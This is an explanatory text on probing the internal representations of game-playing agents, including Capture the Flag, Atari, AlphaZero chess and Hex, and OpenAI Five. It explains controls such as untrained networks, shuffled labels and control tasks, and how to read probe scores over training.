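The FTW agent's average probe score rose during training, and the scores for individual features rose at different times. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, the agent learned first about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. It learned what was immediately useful about the flags before it learned about tagging and its teammate's situation.

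The paper's description suggests that the agent learned these facts in order of their usefulness, and the changes in its rewards fit this. Early in training, the agent gave a large reward weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents capturing the flag both doubled. Facts about tagging also became easier to decode later than facts about picking up the flag.

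There are at least two other explanations. The first is that the agent sees its own base more often. Players start each game there and return whenever an opponent tags them, so even an agent that moves at random sees it a lot. It sees the opponents' base only after crossing the map, and can't pick up the flag before it gets there. This alone could produce the first part of the order. The second explanation is that some features are easier to recognise by sight. A base with walls of one colour is easy to recognise, while a teammate's situation may depend on a small figure in the distance or on events out of sight.

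The apparent order of learning also depends on where the probe scores start. Suppose that, before any training, probes score 0.80 on "Am I in my base?" because of the coloured walls and 0.50 on a question about the teammate. If the same amount of training then closes half of the gap to a perfect score on each, the scores become 0.90 and 0.75. The agent seems to have learned about its base first, although it has made equal progress on both questions. Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an untrained FTW network, whose scores give the starting levels, so a reader should judge the order by the rise above those scores.

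Jaderberg and colleagues describe a single order of learning but do not report how many of the 30 agents followed it. Even if all of them did, that would be weak evidence that the order is general, because weaker agents copy the networks of stronger ones. Independent training runs would be a better test.

After 45,000 games, a tenth of the way through training, many of the FTW agent's units together already encoded whether its teammate was holding the flag. A single neuron highly selective for the same fact appeared only at around 200,000 games. The fact was decodable well before the agent reached human level. The graph of playing strength in DeepMind's announcement shows the agent overtaking average human players at around 100,000 games and strong ones at around 180,000.

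The order in which the agent acquired knowledge partly matches the order in which its behaviour changed. Jaderberg and colleagues tracked behaviour by sorting two-second stretches of play into 32 groups. Waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear was common early in training. Following the teammate became very common in the middle and then mostly disappeared, and defending the home base became more frequent again towards the end. The early waiting fits the probe results, because an agent needs to recognise the opponents' base to wait there, and the base was among the first things that probes could decode.

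The teammate's possession of the flag fits the pattern less well. It was decodable before the agent's habit of following its teammate peaked, and the trained agent still had a neuron for it after mostly dropping that habit. Perhaps the agent had found other uses for the information, such as deciding when to defend. Timing alone cannot show how the agent used it, and the researchers did not alter the hidden state to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

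### "Purely through RL-based training"

No agent received the answers to the 40 questions during training, but the agents had more guidance than Jaderberg and colleagues' descriptions suggest. The researchers point out that they never trained the agents to model any of this knowledge, and conclude that the concepts emerged spontaneously, "purely through RL-based training". In their announcement, they add that the agents are never told anything about the rules and learn from one signal per match, whether their team won.

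A self-play agent rewarded only at the end of each game did not learn to play. In FTW training, winning determines which agents and reward weights are kept, while the network learns from the 13 rewarded events. Eleven of these events involve a flag, and the other two are tags of players who are not carrying one. The researchers also set the sign of each starting weight, positive for events that help the agent's team and negative for those that hurt it. Later random changes of 20% up or down never reverse a sign. Encoding who holds which flag would help an agent predict these rewards.

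All the agents in the study also trained on two auxiliary tasks, extra exercises that shape a network while it learns to play. In reward prediction, the network sees three consecutive observations and predicts the reward that follows. Half of the examples lead to a non-zero reward. Since most rewarded events involve flags, the task trains the network to recognise scenes such as a flag lying within reach. In pixel control, the network learns to act in ways that change parts of the image as much as possible. This is itself a form of reinforcement learning, with an artificial reward, so it fits the word "purely" better than reward prediction does. Jaderberg and colleagues write that optimising such extra targets "positively shapes the shared latent representation", the internal variables that the agent also uses to choose its actions.

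The FTW agent also had a training objective that the self-play agent lacked. Its slow LSTM predicts how those shared variables will develop until its next update, and training penalises differences between this prediction and what the fast LSTM computes after receiving the new observations. The penalty favours representations of things that last for a second or so and can be predicted, such as flag status. This may explain part of the FTW agent's advantage on the probes.

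Studies of other agents suggest that such exercises can affect what an agent represents. Earlier work found that training agents to predict can give them rich knowledge of their surroundings, and Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) probed such agents in a 3D environment using questions in English. *SkyNet* (2026), a study of planning in games with hidden information, tests the effect of auxiliary tasks more directly. It fits linear probes to a baseline network and to one trained with auxiliary outputs to track hidden information. Only the network with the extra outputs reached a positive R² on both features that concern hidden cards. For the true score difference, its R² was −0.33, against −1.06 for the baseline. Both values are worse than always guessing the mean, so the extra outputs helped without making the feature decodable.

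The *SkyNet* result shows that auxiliary tasks can change what a linear probe finds. It is weak evidence of the size of the effect in Capture the Flag, because *SkyNet*'s auxiliary outputs are much closer to the facts its probes test than pixel control is to the status of a flag. Measuring the effect there would require training FTW agents on the 13 rewards alone, then testing whether probes of their hidden states can answer the same 200 questions. The self-play agent can't be used for this comparison because it was also trained on reward prediction and pixel control.

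## Does a high probe score show that training produced the representation?

A high score on unseen games shows that a feature is linearly decodable, but the agent's training may have contributed little to that score. The feature may already be easy to read from the agent's observations, and a network with random weights may make it easier still. The probe is also trained, and it may have learned to compute most of the feature itself. Researchers test for these possibilities with controls, which are comparison probes that show how much of a score is explained by something other than the agent's training.

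### What a network can add to its input

A network computes its hidden state h from the history x of observations and actions. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, h cannot carry more information about a feature y than x does:

I(y; x) ≥ I(y; h)

Here, I denotes mutual information, measured in bits. A yes-or-no feature that is true half the time has one bit of uncertainty. If the history removes 0.7 bits of that uncertainty, training cannot produce a hidden state that removes more.

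The limit comes from the whole history, so a hidden state can carry more information about the game than the current screen does, but that information must have arrived at some point. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrated this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, using a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They probed networks that learn to predict the effects of actions, and compared each probe's error with that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. A single image doesn't show how fast the pole is moving, and for two types of network that received one image at a time, the error for velocities was about 130% of the control's. It fell to between 1% and 2% when the researchers also supplied the true velocities.

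Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations contain as much information as the input, because someone could in principle reconstruct the input from them. They applied this to BERT, a network that represents each word of a sentence by a vector, and concluded that its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same reasoning covers a network with random weights, as long as it also gives different inputs different activations. Trained and untrained networks may therefore contain the same information, in which case training can change only how easy that information is to extract.

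A probe's score gives a lower bound on how much information the hidden state carries about a feature. Suppose a feature is true half the time and a probe always assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct answer. The remaining uncertainty is at most −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, so the hidden state must carry at least 0.68 bits about the feature. A more flexible probe may raise this bound for the same hidden state, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, which is good advice for measuring information. But to find out what training changed, a researcher needs a probe simple enough that its score depends on how easily the feature can be read from the hidden state, because a sufficiently powerful probe could do equally well on the trained and untrained networks.

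Random weights can also make a feature easier to read. An earlier example had a feature that is true when two units are equal, which no linear probe can read from those two units. If the units x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a third unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) changes this:

| x₁ | x₂ | Third unit | Feature | x₁ + x₂ − 2 × third unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | True | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | False | 1 |
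| 0 | 1 | 0 | False | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | True | 0 |

The third unit's weights don't need to be trained. Almost any unit of this form works if it is on for some of the four combinations and off for others, and a layer of several hundred random units very probably contains one. A random recurrent network can do something similar with past observations, because its hidden state retains traces of them for a while.

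### What each control rules out

The simplest control always outputs the most common answer. *When Does Reward Teach State?* corrects a probe's accuracy for that of this control ("majority" in the formula) and calls the result recovery:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

If a flag is at home in 90% of moments, always answering "at home" is 90% accurate. A probe with 95% accuracy makes half as many errors, so its recovery is (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5. AUCROC needs no such correction because a constant answer always scores 0.5.

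If a probe predicts a feature better than always guessing the most common class, the activations are related to that feature. Comparing it with a probe on the raw input tests whether the network made the feature easier to read. If the agent has a memory, a probe on the current screen alone is too weak a control, because even an untrained recurrent network retains some information about earlier screens.

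A stronger control is a network with the same architecture but random weights, such as the untrained FTW network. The researcher runs it on the same recorded games and fits the same kind of probe. This accounts for how easily the probe could decode the feature from the input itself and for what random units add. If the trained network scores clearly higher, training must have made the feature easier to decode. Random weights vary between draws, so several untrained networks are better than one.

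Training a probe on shuffled labels checks for leaks between training and test data. The shuffled labels have no real relationship to the activations, so a score above chance on unseen moments points to a leak. Swapping the label sequences of whole games can reveal a leak between neighbouring moments, because neighbours still tend to share a label and a probe can beat chance just by recognising moments close to its training data. Shuffling the labels of individual moments would miss this leak because neighbours would no longer share a label.

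Comparing a probe with a shuffled control doesn't show where a representation came from. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained networks that received the true positions and velocities of the cart and pole as input. The probes' velocity errors for these networks were only 0.7% to 2.3% of the shuffled control's, but the velocities were already in the input.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Random labels can also measure a probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed this idea for language networks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In their real task, the probe had to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its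 label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested ELMo, a network that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence, and an untrained network for comparison:

| Network | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Non-linear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
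| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On the first layer, the non-linear probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task, but more than 20 points better at memorising random labels. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the network. Linear probes also memorise, and this one learned 71.2% of the random labels even with 45 possible labels.

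Similar probe scores for a trained and an untrained network are weak evidence that training had no effect. The probe on ELMo's second layer beats the probe on the untrained network by only 0.3 points on the real task, but the untrained network's probe is about ten points better at the control task, so it is less selective. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the untrained network's probe relied more on recognising individual words, while the probe on ELMo's second layer must have relied on properties that emerged in training.

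A control task in a game requires groups of moments that appear in both the training and the test games. If the game has fixed rooms, a researcher could toss a coin for each room and use the result as the label whenever the agent is there. A probe that learns these labels easily might also predict whether an enemy is nearby by memorising which rooms usually contain enemies. Rooms would not work as groups in Capture the Flag, because the map changes from game to game.

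Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises probes for memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The best solution to a control task is a look-up table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly. They prefer to compare the information in a network's activations with the information in a reduced version of them, such as word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. By this measure, BERT gave more information about parts of speech than one such baseline in only five of eleven languages. For a game-playing agent, the current screen could serve as the reduced version, and the difference would indicate how much information the agent's memory adds.

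Another objection is that accuracy on a control task, which uses random labels, depends on the network as well as the probe. This accuracy fell substantially in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) when a random network replaced the trained one, but it was higher on the untrained network in Hewitt and Liang's results. Both results conflict with the idea that control-task accuracy measures only the probe's own ability to learn.

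The choice between the two criteria may matter less than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity has very similar errors to Pimentel and colleagues' measure if both use cross-entropy, a score based on the probabilities that a probe assigns. In its experiments, selectivity based on accuracy correlated only weakly with their measure (0.09 to 0.16), but the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated about as weakly with each other.

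*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise many labels gets a worse score even if it is accurate, so researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining neural networks, presents them as a baseline for probes.

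### The untrained network in Atari games

Anand and colleagues included an untrained network in their tests on 22 Atari games, and it did surprisingly well. They took their labels from the Atari 2600's 128 bytes of memory, where programmers stored facts such as the score, the current room and the positions of objects. They used annotated copies of the games' code to work out which bytes held which facts, and labelled 308 variables.

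A byte has 256 possible values, so each probe was a linear classifier with 256 outputs. A probe on 256 activations had 65,536 weights. The researchers trained each probe on 35,000 frames, used 5,000 more to decide when to stop training, and tested it on another 10,000. They dropped variables that hardly varied and test frames that duplicated training frames.

All the networks had the same basic design. One kept its random weights, and one, the autoencoder, learned to compress and reconstruct the screen. Others learned by next-frame prediction or contrastive predictive coding (CPC). Anand and colleagues' own method, ST-DIM, trains a network to match each frame with small patches of the frame that follows. The supervised network learned from the labels and indicates how high the scores could go. These are the mean F1 scores on games played by random agents:

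| Variables | Majority class | Untrained | Autoencoder | Next frame | CPC | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and display | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
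| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Mean over games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

ST-DIM's mean probe score is 0.54 above the majority-class baseline, and the untrained network already achieves 0.30 of that, more than half. The untrained network's share varies with the type of variable. It is 0.45 out of 0.74 for the game score and other displays, probably because digits in a fixed place are easy to read from almost any set of features, but only 0.05 out of 0.37 for small objects such as balls and missiles. The flag display in Capture the Flag is more like a score than a ball, so probes for flag status particularly need an untrained network as a control.

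Training can also make features harder for a probe to read. The autoencoder's mean score is lower than the untrained network's, and in the game Freeway the autoencoder scored 0.01 while the untrained network scored 0.50.

None of these networks learned from reward. Anand and colleagues also probed agents that had trained for 50 million frames with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On recordings of such agents' play, probes of the trained agents had a mean F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.38 for probes of the untrained network and 0.11 for the majority-class baseline. Probes of the trained agents scored higher than those of the untrained network in only one of the 22 games, Tennis. In Pong, the PPO agent won by the maximum 21 points, but its probe score was 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the untrained network.

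An agent that wins every point at Pong almost certainly responds to the ball's position. But the probe is scored on predicting the exact value of a byte, so placing the ball one pixel off counts as an error. The agent may need to represent only whether the ball is above or below its paddle, and training may have discarded finer details that a random network preserves. Anand and colleagues described these results as preliminary.

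The 2019 benchmark's networks see one frame at a time. Later work on agents that process several frames has found more accurate representations, though in different tasks. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's three simple control tasks, position errors were mostly between 0% and 7% of the shuffled control's, and velocity errors between 3% and 22%. Reward still did not reliably indicate what the networks had learned. One agent that received an image and the true velocities earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 of an agent that received the full state. A probe could decode velocities from the first agent with an error below 2%. But its predictions of its own activations 30 steps ahead had an R² of only 0.05, so it did not have an accurate model of how the cart and pole move.

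### When reward alone teaches a hidden state

Much of what probes look for in Atari games is visible on the screen, but *When Does Reward Teach State?* uses tasks in which the agent never sees the state being probed. Each task is a small machine that changes state as it receives symbols. The agent sees the symbols and chooses about half of them, and the rest are random. It receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the agent is rewarded if the number of 1s is even at the end. The latest symbol doesn't reveal whether the count is even, so the agent has to keep track.

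The study scores each agent's success as a fraction of the best possible rate, which can be calculated exactly for such machines. It also trains the same type of recurrent network directly on the labels. This network predicts the state perfectly, so a low probe score for an agent reflects what the agent learned rather than the network's capacity.

Training on reward alone produced a representation of the state only under some conditions. With A2C, a weak learning algorithm, agents did no better than random play on the parity task, and the probe was 1 percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common class. With PPO, success rose from 0.66 to 0.79 of the optimum, and the probe's margin rose from 1 to 13 points. In a second task, the symbols form a binary number that must be divisible by three. Training A2C five times as long on this task raised success from 0.51 to 0.95 and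 the probe's margin from 2 to 34 points. The same extra training made no difference on the parity task.

A possible explanation is that random symbols hide the effects of early choices. Suppose the agent adds a 1 and the environment later adds a random 0 or 1. The final count is then equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent chose, so the average reward is the same for either choice. This holds if the agent ignores later symbols, as it may early in training. An agent that responds to them can avoid the problem.

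Parity is a permutation automaton, a machine in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Different starting states therefore stay different whatever symbols follow, so the agent can't work out the current state from the last few symbols alone. The study tested agents on 153 new, randomly generated machines and counted a failure when mean recovery over five training runs was below 0.5. Agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 other machines. These rates depend on the mix of machines, which was chosen deliberately. The kind expected to be hardest makes up only about 1% of suitable random machines.

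Agents usually played poorly on the machines where the probe failed. Their median success on these 106 machines was 0.48 of the optimum, and only two reached 0.85, so a high reward without a decodable state was possible but rare. Agents could also play poorly when the state was decodable. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe's margin was 62 points, but the agents achieved only 0.41 of the optimum.

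Probing an agent on its own play (on-policy) can inflate its probe score, because its play may keep the machine in a few states that are easy to tell apart. The study therefore repeated the probes on sequences of random symbols (off-policy). On a task that involves divisibility by five, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26, and the number of failed machines rose from 106 to 112. For Capture the Flag, the equivalent test would run the agent's network on recordings of other players. A lower score could mean that the original score was inflated or that the network works less well in unfamiliar situations.

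The study also tested whether agents used the decoded state by editing their hidden states along the decoded direction. In a task where the sequence had to end in 101, the edit made the agent switch to the action that the new state called for in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run. Random edits of the same size did so in 4% to 7% of cases. In two of the five runs, the edits worked no better than random ones, even though the state was decodable. In seven agents trained with an extra objective for representing the state, the edits worked in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random ones.

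### Reporting a probe score

A report should give the scores of the controls next to the main score, all from the same recorded games. Here is an invented example for "my teammate holds the flag":

| Probe | AUCROC |
|---|---|
| Trained agent's hidden state | 0.93 |
| Current screen | 0.74 |
| Untrained networks, mean of five | 0.81 |
| Trained agent, labels swapped between games | 0.50 |

Training accounts for only part of the rise from 0.50 to 0.93 in the first row, because random weights already give 0.81 (third row). The last row shows no sign of a leak.

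The report should also specify the type of probe, how many activations it receives, how often the feature is true, and how many games were used to train and test it. It should identify who played those games, since a score on the agent's own games may not hold for games played by others. If the probe is flexible enough to memorise, a control task shows how much it can learn by itself. If the claim is about a training method rather than one agent, the report should give the range of scores over several independent training runs.

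## How has the growth of game knowledge been tracked in chess, Hex and Dota 2 agents?

The Capture the Flag study followed an agent's probe scores through training, but it probed only the hidden state and did not test whether changes in the scores matched changes in play. Other researchers have probed every layer of a chess network, compared probe scores with tests of play in Hex, and tried to predict Dota 2 events a minute or more in advance.

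### What-when-where plots in chess

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero moves. The network learns from AlphaZero's games against itself to predict the moves ranked highly by the search and the games' results. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps and probed it alone, so their scores measure what it computes before any search.

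McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for material (the total value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and other features. These 93 are versions of only 13 basic concepts, for different sides and stages of the game. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves. Most of these are narrower, such as whether the player to move is in check or has a pawn pinned to the king.

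For each concept, they fitted a separate probe at each of the network's 20 layers and at many checkpoints. A what-when-where plot shows all the scores for one concept (what) as heights above a grid, with training steps along one side (when) and layers along the other (where). Here is a small invented grid of R² scores:

| Probe reads | Untrained | 32,000 steps | 128,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
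| Layer 5 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Layer 10 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Layer 20 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The grid includes two controls, the raw input in the top row and the untrained network in the "Untrained" column. In this example, training raised the score at layer 10 from 0.12 to 0.75, and some of what a probe can read at layer 10 is no longer linearly decodable at layer 20. As another control, McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere.

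In many of the real plots, scores are low on both control edges and stay low until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training. They then rise quickly over the first layers and level off by about layer 10. For Stockfish's total score for a position, R² began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, exceeded 0.75 at layer 10 by 64,000 steps and levelled off at around 128,000.

The rise over the early layers is partly due to the network's use of convolutions. Each convolution combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop needs several layers to cross the board. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into recurring patterns, one in the first layer showed diagonal moves of at most three squares. A probe for "can I capture the opponent's queen?" can therefore detect only short-range captures in the earliest layers.

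The score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept rising throughout the network. This concept depends on what the opponent could do next, so McGrath and colleagues take the result as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead.

For most other concepts, the later layers added little. Those layers may be used to select a move, or to compute something that isn't on the list of human concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a later search for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack.

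### What the sparse probes measured

A rising score does not always mean that a concept has become linearly decodable in the ordinary sense, as the results for material show. McGrath and colleagues included a simple version of material that counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Probes could read each side's total from the input and from every layer even before training, but they could read the difference between the totals only after training.

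This is odd, because the difference is a weighted sum of the inputs, which a linear probe can compute exactly. McGrath and colleagues attribute the result to the penalty that pushes most of a probe's weights to zero. The input has a separate entry for each kind of piece on each square, so the exact sum needs about 600 non-zero weights, and the penalty prevents the probe from using that many. Training concentrates the difference in a few activations, where a sparse probe can find it, but an unpenalised linear probe could have read it from the input all along. Some of the other rises may have the same explanation.

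The penalty also makes scores depend on the size of the activations. If all activations double, weights half as large give the same output with half the penalty. A concept's score could then rise even if the pattern of activations that encodes it hasn't changed. Rescaling the activations to a standard size before fitting each probe would prevent this.

McGrath and colleagues also note that sparse probes can underrate concepts that the network stores square by square. Suppose the network has 64 activations, one for each square, and each turns on when the opponent's queen can be captured on that square. A sparse probe may use only the activations for squares where this happens most often, and so miss captures elsewhere even though the network represents them.

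Low scores are also hard to interpret for concepts that involve judgement. Stockfish's threat score combines many kinds of threat and gives each a value. A probe may predict this score badly because the network does not compute the threats, or because it weights them differently than Stockfish does.

Some of the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score support the second possibility. In twelve of the most extreme errors, the probe rated the position as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs to anticipate the rest. These errors probably reflect a difference between the two programs more than a failure of the probe.

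A high score can also come from a different concept that usually occurs alongside the one being tested. This is hard to rule out by intervening, because changing one concept in a chess position often changes others, and editing the activations may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal play.

### From decodable concepts to evaluation and play

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and found that concepts developed in much the same way. Two runs are a small sample, but they suggest that the shape of the plots is not due to one particular set of random starting weights.

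Networks with similar concepts did not always play alike. The researchers compared four training runs on the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening in which Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply 86% to 89%. A probe for king safety or material would not reveal this difference.

To connect concepts with the network's evaluation of a position, McGrath and colleagues used a regression that runs in the opposite direction from a probe. They predicted the network's estimate of the result, v, from a list c of concept values:

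v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), and each weight in w shows how strongly the evaluation varies with one concept. When c contained only differences in piece counts, the weights approached the piece values in chess textbooks by about 128,000 steps. With Stockfish's broader concepts, the weights for material and space (control of the centre) were reliably nonzero by 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became reliably nonzero only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 steps, when probe scores for these concepts also rose sharply.

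The order in which concepts emerge depends partly on how one decides that a weight has appeared. The 2021 preprint describes space as emerging late in training, while the version published in 2022 lists it among the first two concepts to emerge. The published version averages three training runs and uses a statistical test, which can detect a weight while it is still small.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, provided a check that did not depend on probes by examining games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. He found that AlphaZero had a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one at 32,000, and that its understanding of king safety improved after that. The 32,000-step checkpoint won all 100 games against the 16,000-step one. The network's opening moves changed most quickly between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, around the time that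 many concepts became decodable. All of this evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not change a concept inside the network to see whether its evaluation changed.

### Did play or decodability change first in Hex?

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a hexagonal grid, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent for 9-by-9 Hex at about 20 training checkpoints. In a workshop paper earlier that year, *Where, When & Which Concepts Does AlphaZero Learn?*, the same five researchers also examined how an agent represents and uses Hex concepts.

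They probed for nine patterns that players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

The researchers generated the boards for the probes rather than taking them from games. For each pattern, they made 2,500 boards, with the pattern in various places among random enemy pieces. To make boards without the pattern, they moved its pieces to random cells. They trained a linear probe on about 2,000 boards and tested it on the rest.

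As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board by a fixed scheme and probed the network's activations on the scrambled boards. Selectivity was the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on scrambled ones. This control suits the Hex network especially well because the network's design contains no information about which cells touch. With random weights, it should process real and scrambled boards in much the same way, so selectivity should start near zero. The convolutions in AlphaZero's chess network already encode which squares are neighbours, so the same control could show some selectivity there even before training.

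Lovering and colleagues tested the agent's use of each pattern on 100 further boards. For patterns that help a player connect, they arranged the boards so that the agent wins only if it uses the pattern correctly. On a bridge board, for example, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the agent loses unless it fills the other.

They then found the checkpoint at which each measure first rose 5% above its baseline. Play reached this point before probe accuracy did. The agent began to pass more of the tests about halfway through training, first with search and later with the network alone. Search can find the right reply to an attack on a bridge by trying out moves, even if the network does not recognise the pattern. Since the network learns to imitate the search, it may come to represent the pattern afterwards.

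Search contributed to the play but not to the activations, so this result does not mean that the network used patterns before encoding them. It would be fairer to compare the probe with the moves the network chooses without search. The order may also depend on the measure, since a 5% gain on one test may not reflect as much learning as a 5% gain on another. The network's preference for the correct move had begun to grow before the agent reliably chose it, so a more sensitive test of play would have detected the improvement earlier in training.

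Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the representation caused the agent's play. One step toward this would be to check whether the agent fails on the boards where the probe misses the pattern.

They also found that probes did best in the final layers for patterns that could win the game at once, and in the middle layers for patterns that were useful but not yet decisive. Lovering and colleagues see a similar division in the chess plots, where check is easiest to read in higher layers and the balance of material in lower ones.

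Tests of play can underestimate an agent's game knowledge. Two of the nine patterns involve cells that can no longer affect the result. At the end of training, the agent still filled such cells in 25% of the tests. But its reward for a win does not depend on how long the game takes, so a wasted move does not reduce the reward once the win is safe. In one winning position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Probes for these two patterns also scored lower, perhaps because representing them would have earned the network little extra reward in training.

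### Predicting future events in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight to destroy each other's base, and a typical game lasts about 40 minutes. The agent OpenAI Five controls each character with an LSTM. Raiman and colleagues probed the LSTM's hidden state for information about objectives that a team has yet to take, such as destroying a tower. Their probes were small non-linear networks, so a good prediction shows that the information can be decoded, but not that a linear probe could decode it. A non-linear probe may also compute more of the prediction itself than a linear probe would.

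They trained the probes on a label that fades with distance from the event:

yₜ = max(γ·yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is slightly below 1. We calculate the labels backwards from the event. With γ = 0.9 and an event at the fourth of five steps, the labels are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. An event T steps away gives a label of γᵀ. If several events lie ahead, the maximum means that only the nearest one determines the label. For rewards such as gold, Raiman and colleagues used a sum instead of the maximum, so that all future rewards contribute to the label.

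OpenAI Five trains on slices of play that last 34 seconds, or 256 steps, and a tower may fall long after a slice ends. To compute the label, Raiman and colleagues use the probe's own prediction at the end of the slice in place of the missing future. If that prediction is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, the label one step earlier is 0.54. Reinforcement learning often trains value functions in the same way. With this method, labels for distant events depend partly on the probe's own predictions, and errors in those predictions can spread.

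The actual γ was 1 − 1/900. If it applies once per step, an event that is certain to happen in 30 seconds has a label of about 0.78, and one that is certain to happen in 90 seconds has a label of about 0.47. The output also depends on how likely the event is. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in 30 seconds and otherwise doesn't happen, its average label is 0.6 × 0.78, or about 0.47. The probe's output alone cannot distinguish this event from the certain one 90 seconds away.

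Raiman and colleagues scored the probes by turning each output into a yes or a no, using a threshold chosen on 4,000 games. They then measured recall and F1 on 1,000 games of self-play. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best around version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Probes on later versions also made their first correct prediction of an objective earlier.

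### Is predicting an objective the same as planning it?

Raiman and colleagues conclude that OpenAI Five plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Their examples from two games against OG, then the world champions, fit this interpretation. In the first game, the probes predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later OpenAI Five was about to destroy them. In the second, the predicted targets included a tower on the left of the enemy base until an enemy character came to defend it, which could reflect a change of plan.

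But an event can be predictable without being planned, as with the Capture the Flag agent's arrival at the opponents' base. If a team has just won a fight and is near an undefended tower, the tower will probably fall even if the agent only chooses a good action at each step.

Successful prediction of an objective is not enough to show that the agent intends it. Probes also predicted when the enemy would destroy the agent's buildings, which the agent does not plan for, and those predictions improved for longer. The agent may anticipate the enemy's plans, perhaps because in self-play the enemy is a version of itself.

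The timing of the first correct prediction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe that raises many false alarms can easily be early by chance. Suppose a probe outputs "yes" at random 5% of the time and we check it once a second. The chance that it outputs "yes" at least once between 90 and 60 seconds before a tower falls is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. F1 penalises false alarms, but an overall F1 doesn't show how reliable the probe is at a particular time before the event. For that, we need separate precision and recall figures for events 30, 60 and 90 seconds away.

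Raiman and colleagues did not compare probes on the hidden state with probes on the raw observations. If a probe on the observations predicts the next tower just as early, the result can be explained without a plan stored in memory. A better test would use situations where two towers are equally easy to attack. If a probe on the hidden state predicts which tower the team will choose, and editing that state makes the team attack the other one, planning becomes a much better explanation.

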